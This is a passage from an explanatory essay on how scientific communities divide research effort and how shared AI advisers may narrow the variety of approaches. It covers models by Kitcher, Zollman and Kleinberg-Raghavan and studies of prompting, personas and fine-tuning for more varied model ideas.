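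Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this idea to explain why science gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first and almost none to a rival who was a week behind. He argues that this rule serves to allocate researchers among approaches, and that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. If every success earned the same credit regardless of order, the researchers in the example would compare 6% with 3% and all choose the first approach.

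The rule can fail if an approach needs a minimum number of people. If the second approach needs 15, for example, a researcher who switches to it alone has no chance of a prize, so the field can get stuck with everyone on the first. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. If 15 people moved together, each would have a 1.6% chance of the prize instead of 1.2%. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that governments can also intervene, for instance by funding neglected work or changing how long patents last.

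A more serious problem is that the models assume researchers know how crowded each approach is and how likely it is to succeed. On the University of Pennsylvania project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg writes that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions, the models behaved in a qualitatively different way. They think this undermines the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour. The models also leave out what researchers learn from one another's results along the way.

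Brainstorming with a shared model makes the first of these assumptions harder to satisfy. A chatbot's answer doesn't show how many other people received it. If each of the 50 researchers thinks no one else received the suggestion, they will compare 6% with 3% and all choose the first approach, even though they all want the prize. They may find out about the competition only when someone else publishes.

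### Why a more accurate shared adviser can leave the group worse off

Suppose two researchers each choose a direction, and each, judging independently, picks a workable one half the time. A model that gives both the same advice is right 60% of the time. If both follow the model, each is more likely to pick a workable direction, but the chance that at least one of them does falls from 75% to 60%, because both fail whenever the model is wrong.

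Whether this is a loss depends on how much a second success is worth. Using the model raises the expected number of researchers on a workable direction from 1 to 1.2, so if a second success is worth as much as the first, the pair should use it.

In the hiring model of Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a shared adviser can, more surprisingly, reduce even the total. Two firms each want to hire one candidate. They can't observe the candidates' true values, so they rely on rankings, which are noisy versions of the true order. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Firms that use the algorithm get identical lists, while firms that use their own evaluators get independent but less accurate ones.

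The result requires two conditions:

1. If two independent, equally accurate lists have different top candidates, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second one on that list. The firm that hires second would then rather use a fresh list than take the runner-up from its rival's.
2. The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate list, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

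The argument starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. If the firm uses its own evaluator at that point and the rival then switches from the algorithm to its own, the firm gains, by the second condition. Because the firms are symmetric, both do better when neither uses the algorithm than when both do. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at that point, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, yet both would still be better off if neither used it.

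The harm occurs only over a limited range of accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan mapped the outcomes for one type of ranking error. When the algorithm was barely better than the evaluators, either one firm used it and the other didn't, or both chose at random whether to use it. When it was somewhat better, both firms used it, but its accuracy didn't make up for the lost independence. When it was much better, both firms used it and benefited.

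The result also depends on the type of error. It always holds in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. But in the Plackett–Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a random draw that favours better candidates, sharing a list makes no difference. With another type of error, in one case with 15 candidates, a firm did better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate independent one.

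The losses in the worked examples are small. In one case with three candidates and two firms, the shared algorithm lowered the total by about 4%. In another with four candidates and three firms, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* proves that firms choosing for themselves get at least half the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources of advice, but this still allows a loss of up to 50%. The proof also assumes that candidates' values are never negative and, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. An adviser with a strong popularity bias might violate the second assumption by consistently ranking a famous approach above a better one. If advice can violate that assumption without limit, there is no limit on the loss either.

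Research differs from hiring in ways that make a shared list more harmful in some respects and less harmful in others. Two labs, unlike two firms, can make the same choice, so a shared list can lead to duplicated work, which the hiring model leaves out. But a chatbot doesn't give everyone an identical list, and two groups working on the same problem can check each other's work.

### Can a diverse group beat a group of the best?

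So far, we have assumed that researchers working on the same approach are equally able. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argue that a randomly selected team can outperform a team of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike. They use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, not differences in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

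Their evidence includes a simulation in which each of 2,000 positions on a circle has a value and the task is to find the highest. A problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. For example, [12, 4, 13] checks the position 12 steps ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with 4 steps and 13, and repeats the cycle until none of them helps. In a team, each member continues from where the last one got stuck. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, a team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten with the highest individual averages.

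Hong and Page also presented a theorem to explain why. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four positions, two of which have equal values. One solver gets stuck at the first of these two. Another solver can move from there to the second, and that move satisfies the theorem's assumption, but no solver can improve on the second position. Ruling out equal values fixes the problem.

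The corrected assumptions already imply that all the solvers together always find the best position, that the best solver alone sometimes fails, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Thompson illustrates the proof with six solvers. If you draw 50 times at random from the six, with repeats allowed, the group will almost certainly include all of them. If you draw 10,000 times and keep the best 50, they will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. The first group does better, but no real hiring pool consists of copies of the same few people. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also derives what it calls trivial corollaries from the theorem's assumptions.

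Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributes it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. In her runs, teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median random team. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (Kuehn, 2017) calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds value in her point about randomization. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer, 2019) argues that diversity does explain the result, and that the dispute shows we need clearer ways to measure diversity.

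The measure does seem to be part of the problem. It compares two solvers position by position, so it treats [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2] as completely different even though they use the same steps. In the run that Thompson prints, the ten best solvers score 120 for diversity and a random ten score only slightly more, 131. But the best ten use only ten of the 20 possible step lengths, while the random ten use 19. Three of the best solvers use 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. This is only one run, but it fits Hong and Page's explanation that the best solvers are alike and get stuck in the same places.

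Thompson's criticism of the theorem still looks right in substance. Even if diversity explains the simulation's results, one artificial search task is weak evidence about research teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models don't reliably show whether or when it does. Kitcher's argument doesn't depend on whether diversity beats ability. It requires only that each additional person adds less to an approach than the one before.

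How a community should divide its researchers probably depends on the task. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a relay team, for which a coach should pick the fastest runners. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity more important than individual ability for estimating quantities, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

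## When a community settles on one approach too early

A field that starts with its researchers well divided among different approaches can still lose that division, because people change direction as results come in. When they share those results, an early mistake can spread and lead them to drop the better approach before anyone has tested it properly. This is called premature convergence. Several models of scientific communities show how it can happen, though most of them predate chatbots.

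### How two unlucky experiments can end a line of research

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers who can use either an old treatment with a known success rate or a new one that might be better or worse. Using the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one. The researchers start with different beliefs about how likely the new treatment is to be better, and each uses whichever treatment they think is better.

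Suppose the new treatment really is better, but the two researchers who try it both get disappointing results. All four agree that a disappointing result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each disappointing result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Researcher D starts with a probability of 0.66, or odds of 1.94 to 1. Two disappointing results reduce the odds to 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46.

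| Researcher | Starting belief that the new treatment is better | Treatment used | Belief after seeing both results | Belief after seeing only their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | Old | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | Old | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | New | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | New | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If everyone sees both results, all four choose the old treatment, and nobody gathers any more evidence about the better one. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had seen only her own result, she would have kept using the new treatment and might have discovered the mistake.

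The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the new treatment is worse but looks good at first, researchers keep using it until the results show that it is worse.

### Why it can help to share less

Zollman also simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A known method succeeds 50% of the time and a new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers think the new method's rate could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each round has three steps:

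1. Each researcher picks the method they think is better and tries it 1,000 times.
2. They see their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
3. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The simulation ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. The difference between the methods is so small that, in a thousand trials, the better one succeeds fewer than 500 times, and so looks worse, about 46% of the time.

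Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a cycle, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one researcher in the middle whose results everyone can see, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle was the slowest. When Zollman tested every possible network of three to six researchers, those with fewer connections were again generally more reliable but slower.

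A sparse network is more reliable because a run of unlucky results reaches only a few people. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers switched methods in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. In a sparse network, researchers who haven't seen the bad results keep testing the better method, and the others can eventually return to it after seeing the new data. But good results also spread slowly, so a sparse network takes longer.

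Stubbornness can have the same benefit. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman varied how firmly researchers held their starting beliefs. For example, three people might all expect a method to work half the time and then see it succeed in 8 of 12 trials. From least to most stubborn, they might raise their estimates to 60%, 56% and 52%. When Zollman gave researchers very firm beliefs, the complete network became the most reliable, since nobody gave up on a method too quickly.

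However, groups of stubborn researchers in sparse networks did badly, and many still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough for them to be tested and then gives way to agreement. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) also warn that whatever keeps approaches varied can stop a community from agreeing on a successful theory soon enough.

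### The stomach ulcer case

Zollman's main historical example is research on peptic ulcers. In the 19th century, some researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, and others suspected stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 people and reported that no bacteria lived in the stomach, but his staining method was poor at detecting the relevant bacteria. On Zollman's account, the study persuaded nearly everyone to abandon the bacterial hypothesis, and serious work on it resumed only in the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for discovering that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of ulcers.

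*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) disputes that account. Its digital text analysis of the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's paper found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier claims to have found the responsible bacteria had failed to replicate, while treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. Many researchers also thought that ulcers had several causes, including stress and inherited traits, so they weren't choosing between just two theories.

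The case may still be an example of premature convergence. Radomski and colleagues report that Šešelja and Straßer argued, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, that the bacterial hypothesis still had promising lines of inquiry in the 1950s. But if researchers had dropped it before Palmer's study, that study's wide circulation can't have caused them to do so. Radomski and colleagues add that other historical examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find, so the evidence for Zollman's mechanism comes mostly from simulations.

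### Where the effect disappears

In those simulations, limiting communication helps only if the problem is hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found a benefit only if the two methods were almost equally good, the community was small and each round produced little data.

With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell to less than two percentage points when the better method's success rate was raised from 50.1% to 51%. At 52.5%, the two networks did equally well. At that rate, the better method looks worse in only about 5% of rounds, so the group rarely gets enough unlucky results to be misled.

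Sparser networks can also be much slower. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network reached the right answer 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. The cycle reached it 100% of the time but took an average of 1,977 rounds. Hardly any field would accept that delay for less than one percentage point of reliability.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that hiding some of the data is an odd response to a shortage of good data. Researchers could instead keep testing the less promising method for a while, or require more evidence before rejecting it. Either would give the method a fair test and still let everyone use all the data. They found a need for transient diversity in every model they examined, so the case for it is much stronger than the case for limiting communication.

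### Too little exploration

In Zollman's model, researchers always use the method they currently believe is better. In Kummerfeld and Zollman's *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016), each researcher instead usually uses whichever of two methods has had the better average results so far, but tries the other with probability ε. The worse method always yields zero. The better one yields one on average, but with a standard deviation of nine, so a single trial of it yields less than zero about 46% of the time.

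A sparse network does better when ε is low, as in Zollman's earlier work, but a complete network does better when ε is high, because researchers keep generating data on both methods and everyone can use it. Rosenstock and colleagues found that these differences also shrink when the better method is easier to recognize.

Kummerfeld and Zollman argue more broadly that researchers left to themselves explore too little. Someone who tries an unpopular method suffers if it fails, as it probably will, while everyone who sees the result learns from it, so each researcher would rather leave the risk to somebody else. They conclude that actively encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve results.

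The organizational theorist James March described a similar problem inside organizations in 1991. In his model, employees learn from the organization's shared beliefs, and the organization revises those beliefs to match what its best-informed employees think. If employees adopt the shared beliefs too quickly, their differences disappear before the organization can learn from them.

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in networks. When people copied successful neighbours more often, the group improved faster at first but explored less in the long run. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks and on groups that include AI, reports that fast communication works best with a slower copying rule, such as following the majority instead of the top performer. Copying only part of a neighbour's solution also helps keep solutions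 varied.

### Searching for approaches nobody has tried

In Zollman's model, everyone knows which two methods exist. In landscape models, researchers first have to find the good approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon represented research approaches as positions on a map, with more significant approaches at greater heights. Their simulated researchers included followers, who preferred approaches that others had already tried, and mavericks, who avoided those approaches. Groups of followers did better when mavericks joined them.

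The philosopher Johanna Thoma pointed out that Weisberg and Muldoon's own results, which seem to support a mixed community, imply that a group made up entirely of mavericks would do better still. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson went further and argued that errors had led Weisberg and Muldoon to their conclusion about the division of labour.

In Thoma's model, mixing the two types of researchers does help, because explorers find promising areas that the others then work through in detail. The benefit disappears if researchers can't move far from their current approach and know little about work unlike their own. In *Landscapes and Bandits*, Huang argues that landscape models and models like Zollman's can fit into a single framework.

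In a more complicated type of landscape, each approach is a combination of decisions whose values depend on one another. Suppose a lab must choose one of two drugs and one of two doses. The first drug scores 0.6 at the low dose and 0.3 at the high dose, while the second scores 0.4 at the low dose and 1.0 at the high dose. A lab that uses the first drug at the low dose will get a lower score if it changes only the drug or only the dose, so it may never discover that changing both would be best. This position is called a local optimum, and a community can get stuck at one if everybody copies the same lab.

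### Starting from the same belief

None of these older models includes an AI adviser. The simplest way to add one is to assume it gives researchers their starting beliefs. Suppose ten researchers choose between two methods, and each independently has a 40% chance of starting on the better one. The chance that none of them starts on it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If all ten take their starting belief from the same AI model, which also has a 40% chance of favouring the better method, that chance rises to 60%.

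The expected number of researchers who start on the better method is four in both cases, but with the shared belief, either all ten start on it or none do.

| Researchers who take the model's view | Researchers who decide independently | Chance that nobody starts on the better method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 0 | 60% |

Adding two independent researchers to a group that shares a model cuts the risk that everyone misses the better method from 60% to 22%. Without independent researchers, the shared model would have to favour the better method 99.4% of the time to match ten independent researchers who are each right 40% of the time.

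Starting with the wrong method is most serious when using it reveals nothing about the alternative. Zollman gives the example of a researcher who believes that method A succeeds 25% of the time and method B 75%, when A actually succeeds 80% of the time and B 75%. B performs as expected, so the researcher has no reason to try A. If ten people start with the same belief, limiting communication between them won't help, because they will all choose B and have no differing results to preserve.

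A little exploration would help a lot, because if each of the ten tried the other method in 5% of rounds, there would be a 40% chance in every round that at least one of them was testing it. The shared belief also has an advantage, since 40% of the time all ten start on the better method and gather evidence about it quickly. These calculations apply Zollman's model to AI and aren't published findings. Real researchers would fall between the extremes, because they ask the AI different questions and don't always accept its answers.

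### Spreading everyone's results faster

AI tools that search and summarize the literature could also make a community more like a complete network. If Zollman's model applies, the community would then be faster but slightly less reliable, though only on hard problems. Faster circulation could help researchers who know little about work outside their own area. In Thoma's model, that lack of knowledge is one of the conditions that remove the benefit.

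However, AI tools don't spread all results equally. If they keep recommending the same well-known papers, the network looks more like a wheel with those papers in the middle. Bala and Goyal studied an infinite line of researchers who each see only their immediate neighbours' results, and showed that under mild assumptions such a community always finds the better method. Adding a small "royal family" whose results everyone could see removed that guarantee, because unlucky results from the royal family could mislead everyone at once. Treating famous papers as the royal family applies their model to AI tools, which they did not study.

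A published simulation of a community that consults a single AI system comes from Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. In their main setting, an approach consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each depends on nine of the others. The AI can advise on ten of the 20. In each round, 100 researchers choose between three actions:

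- With a 10% chance, a researcher copies the most successful neighbour.
- Otherwise, the researcher may ask the AI, which recommends the best performer's current choices for the ten decisions it covers.
- A researcher who does neither tries changing one decision within their own expertise.

Researchers keep a change only if it improves their results. Fazelpour and colleagues compared these communities with otherwise identical ones without AI. To measure transient diversity, they counted the decisions on which each pair of researchers differed, averaged the counts across pairs, and summed these averages over the whole run. The AI reduced this total by about 25% on average across the settings.

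Moderate use of the AI improved the final results, despite the loss of diversity, when the ten decisions could largely be made separately from the rest. When they depended heavily on the other decisions, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made the final results worse, because what worked for the top performer often didn't suit a lab that had made different choices elsewhere.

Early results were a poor guide to whether the AI was helping. Communities made large early gains with the AI whether each member could explore only five decisions or 15. By the end, the five-decision communities kept a small benefit, but in the 15-decision communities the early gain often turned into a loss. Researchers in the 15-decision communities already covered most of the possibilities between them, so they gained less from the advice and lost more by settling on one approach early.

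Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes. Researchers who accept the AI's advice crowd around the best approach found so far, which may be only a local optimum. Researchers who reject it have used up a round that they could have spent exploring. (Advice tailored to each researcher worked across a wider range of problems, though the simulated AI had perfect knowledge of everyone's situation.)

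This AI is a reasonable stand-in for a tool that spreads current best practice, but a chatbot has no information about which lab is currently performing best. The simulated researchers can also tell immediately whether a suggestion works. In real research that may take years, so Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do more harm in practice than in their model.

### Advice that is out of date

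A model's training data ends at some date, so its advice can reflect conclusions that newer experiments have overturned. Web search reduces this problem, but older conclusions still appear in far more documents than newer ones.

Suppose four new experiments each favour a new method by two to one. A researcher who started out undecided should now put the odds at 16 to 1 in its favour. She also asks an AI model, whose answer is based on older evidence that favours the established method by three to one. If she counts that answer once, the odds fall to 16 to 3, a probability of 84%. If she asks again after each experiment and treats every answer as new evidence, they fall to 16 to 81, or 16%. She could make the same mistake by asking four colleagues who had all consulted the same model.

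Out-of-date advice could occasionally help by keeping people on an approach that a run of bad luck had made unpopular. But it would push everybody in the same direction, whereas stubbornness preserved variety in Zollman's simulations because the stubborn researchers had started with different beliefs. These points apply older ideas to AI, and measuring either effect would require simulations with an outdated AI adviser.

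Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, modelled a related delay without any AI. Their 16 simulated researchers weighed the phlogiston theory of combustion against the oxygen theory. The evidence favoured phlogiston until round 80 and oxygen after that. The community was slow to switch because the new observations had to outweigh the support phlogiston had already built up.

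In another experiment, all the evidence fitted the oxygen theory. Eight researchers measured only gas uptake, and the other eight measured only the change in mass, where the theories differ most. Everyone started out undecided. When the two groups told each other what each theory predicted, but not which one they favoured, the gas group came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Sharing too little can therefore leave part of a community with the worse theory, which is the opposite of the problem in Zollman's example.

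Hallgren and colleagues suggest that an AI system meant to help science should keep considering more than one theory and say how strongly it supports each. They didn't test this with a real AI system, but it seems sensible, because a chatbot that only recommends the better-supported theory gives the same answer whether the evidence favours that theory by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1.

### Knowledge collapse

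Some recent work looks at how people's reliance on AI changes what others can learn over time. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's 2025 definition of knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans". AI answers are easier to get than information from other sources, such as a library, so people use them more and come across less of what the models leave out.

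In Peterson's model, people choose between traditional sources, which cover the full range of knowledge, and AI sources, which cost less but cover mostly the middle of that range. How much knowledge narrows depends on how much people value rare knowledge and whether they notice they are missing it. A researcher who knows that everyone else is using AI sources has a reason to look elsewhere.

March's older model of organizations can also be applied here, with the AI model in place of an organization's shared beliefs. Researchers learn from the AI model, and developers then train the next one on what researchers write. If researchers adopt the AI model's views quickly, their writing contains fewer differences for the next one to learn from. But March studied organizations that can recognize their best-informed members, and a developer who trains on millions of documents may not be able to recognize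 the best-informed writers.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) tested part of this loop with real language models. It trained groups of models on their own combined output for ten rounds and measured their performance on a fixed set of real data. Diversity across the models reduced the decline in performance. But even a diverse group can eventually degenerate, and without new human input it can at best preserve the information it started with. The experiment involved no researchers, so it can't show how much new evidence a scientific community would have to add to prevent the decline.

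## Ways to keep ideas varied while using models

Researchers can change how they prompt a model and when they consult it. Developers can change the model or its interface, and institutions can coordinate suggestions or spread their funding. These changes help a field only if they produce useful alternatives, but the usual measures of variety can give high scores to ideas that differ mainly in wording. For example, *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) reports that two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both products had sensors, tracking and an app.

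### Asking for several ideas at once

The simplest change is to ask for many ideas in one conversation, so that the model can take its earlier answers into account. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) compared requesting each answer separately with requesting them all at once and with requesting them one at a time while showing the model its previous answers. The last two methods gave more varied answers of similar quality. But the study measured variety in vocabulary and in the steps of a computation, so it is only indirect evidence about the variety of ideas.

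Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the narrowing to typicality bias and suggest asking the model for a probability with each answer, a method they call verbalized sampling. In one version of the prompt, given in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), the user requests a set number of responses, each with its estimated probability, and tells the model to sample from the full distribution.

Asking for probabilities may not add much to a plain request for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both requests on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, asking for probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

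A varied list helps a field only if researchers choose different items from it. Suppose a model gives four equally good ideas with probabilities of 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, as in the earlier example of typicality bias. Two researchers who each ask for one idea will get the same one 39% of the time. If both ask for all four and each pick one at random, they will match 25% of the time. If both pick the idea the model lists as most likely, they will match every time.

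Staged prompts separate choosing an idea from writing it up. *Gacha Decoding* describes one method in which the model first writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then turns the plan into a full answer at the default temperature, so that the extra randomness goes into the idea instead of the wording.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, used a planning stage to produce many ideas in parallel without showing the model any examples. The model first proposed five broad directions for a task, then separate calls generated 30 ideas for each direction. The researchers tested this on stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

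They also tried telling the model to make its answer stand out from others it might give to the same task. On its own, this instruction raised the mean distance between ideas by 0.04 to 0.06 and used about 10% more tokens. Combined with the five directions, it raised the distance by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the best of the methods that showed the model earlier ideas achieved almost the same gain but used more than twice as many tokens.

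Automatic quality scores stayed about the same or improved, but no person judged the ideas, and the distances between them came from embeddings. The planning stage may also do little to vary ideas across researchers who work separately, because a model that tends towards certain ideas may tend towards certain directions too. If 50 researchers each request a plan, they could get nearly the same five directions. They would do better to share one plan and divide its directions among themselves.

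### Giving the model a persona

Deng and colleagues tested whether personas could replace the differences in background that make people's ideas vary. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate sessions. To avoid counting different wording as variety, they classified every idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations.

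| Source of the ideas | Different combinations |
| --- | --- |
| People | 208 |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 89 |
| GPT-4o as well-known fitness innovators | 164 |
| GPT-4o as randomly chosen ordinary people | 208 |

The ordinary personas included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Deng and colleagues think that these work better than famous innovators because texts often mention the innovators together, which leads the model to generate similar ideas. The advantage of ordinary personas was smaller in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Without personas, however, its ideas were less varied than GPT-4o's. The first ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people.

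A model that keeps to one persona tends to stay on related ideas. Deng and colleagues reduced this fixation by having the model write short titles, then revise them to differ more from one another before expanding them. Combining ordinary personas with these steps produced more varied ideas than people did. The categories are good evidence that the products differed in substance, but a new combination can still be a bad product.

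Researchers' own profiles may not vary a model's ideas as much as random personas do. When Xu and colleagues gave a model detailed profiles of AI researchers, its suggestions remained as similar as before. People in one subfield have similar profiles, while random personas, such as a retired politician and an ink chemist, have little in common. However, an ink chemist's perspective may not help with a problem in medical imaging.

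Personas can also affect what people write after seeing a model's ideas. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's story experiment by creating ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and styles of thinking, and having GPT-4o write 30 plots as each. Plots by different personas had a mean similarity of 82.9 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for plots from one of Doshi and Hauser's original prompts.

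Wan and Kalman then collected 97 stories from people who could request no plots, one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the 300. Compared with stories written without access to plots, stories were 0.49 points less similar to their group's average when writers had access to one plot, and 0.36 points less similar when they had access to five. Neither difference was statistically significant. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, similarity rose by 0.87 points with access to one and 0.72 points with access to five.

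With only about 32 stories per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. But its margins of error rule out increases as large as the original ones, though only narrowly with access to five plots. The claim that personas made the stories more varied than unaided ones has weaker support. One analysis found this with access to a single plot, but a more conservative check did not.

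The experiment also had no group that received plots from the original prompt, so it can't show that the personas caused the difference from the earlier result. Some of the variety in the plots was probably in tone. The most distinctive persona was a comedy enthusiast whose characters bounced "like lunatics" through the streets. Wan and Kalman compared the stories' similarity and vocabulary, which doesn't show whether the personas led to equally good stories.

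### Thinking before consulting a model

Researchers could write down their own ideas before they open a chatbot, or start by developing its suggestions. None of the four main brainstorming experiments compared the two orders, so the case for thinking first comes mostly from research on fixation. Deng and colleagues cite experiments in which product developers who had seen existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In another, people borrowed from examples even after the experimenters told them not to. If a model's suggestion has the same effect, people should think for themselves before they see it.

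Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a group's ideas were more varied after its members saw many AI examples than after they saw other people's examples. Consulting a model first may therefore do little harm when people would otherwise start from their colleagues' ideas.

Thinking of ideas before using a model also won't help if people then abandon them for the model's. A fair experiment would give everyone the same amount of time with a model, with a random half using it at the start and the rest at the end. Experts would then count the matches among the projects people finally chose. Comparing everything people wrote would favour thinking first, because the early notes of those who did so would be varied even if they later dropped all those ideas.

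### Showing users the common answer

In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built an interface that shows users which answers a model usually gives. It generates 12 answers to the user's prompt, plots them on a map by similarity and shades the most crowded area. Users can then move a slider to get an answer further from that area.

At its strong setting, the slider increased the distance from the average answer by 85% to 167% and reduced the number of stock phrases by 43% to 95%. Part of that reduction is by design, because the system penalizes words from those phrases. Khan and Wester acknowledge that a greater distance may reflect new wording rather than new ideas.

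Khan and Wester also tested the system with 16 people. Participants rated the strong setting's answers as more useful than ordinary ones (3.60 versus 3.10 out of five), but the differences in originality weren't statistically significant. Before Khan and Wester explained the map, only four participants understood the yellow area, and six thought it marked the best answers. Without clear labels, the map could lead people towards the common answer.

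Sampling a model twelve times shows which ideas it tends to suggest, but not how many researchers have already received them. A provider could count similar suggestions and display the total, which would give researchers the information about crowding that the priority rule requires. The provider would have to count differently worded versions of an idea together, and the total would leave out suggestions from other companies' models.

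### Mixing models and training them for variety

Using models from different companies adds less variety than one might expect, as Alemohammad and colleagues' citation test showed. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues provide similar evidence for research ideas in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a list of 273 concepts and methods from papers on language models and asked each model for 300 promising combinations of three.

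Of all the pairs of concepts that appeared in either model's combinations, 11.6% appeared in both. This overlap fell to 8.9% when each model produced all 300 combinations in one conversation. The overlap between random combinations and those from Artiles and colleagues' own method was 1.3%. Similar wording can't explain these figures, since they count shared concepts. A mixture of models could still do better if it matched the model to the question, which is the aim of the routing system in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*.

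Developers can also train models for variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several methods. One keeps rare but good answers in the training data, another gives unusual answers more weight, and a third rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Rewarding novelty alone could teach a model to produce nonsense.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than the target data and others give less varied ones, and that fine-tuning can move both kinds of model closer to the target. Research ideas have no obvious target, since nobody knows how varied a field's ideas should be.

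A more direct approach is to undo part of the post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some of an assistant's layers with the corresponding layers of its base model. On open-ended questions, this gave the most varied answers of the methods tested in all three model families. Precision stayed high, so the extra answers were mostly correct. The method also worked when combined with verbalized sampling. However, research proposals have no answer key, so their correctness can't be checked in the same way.

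### Searching for ideas that researchers overlook

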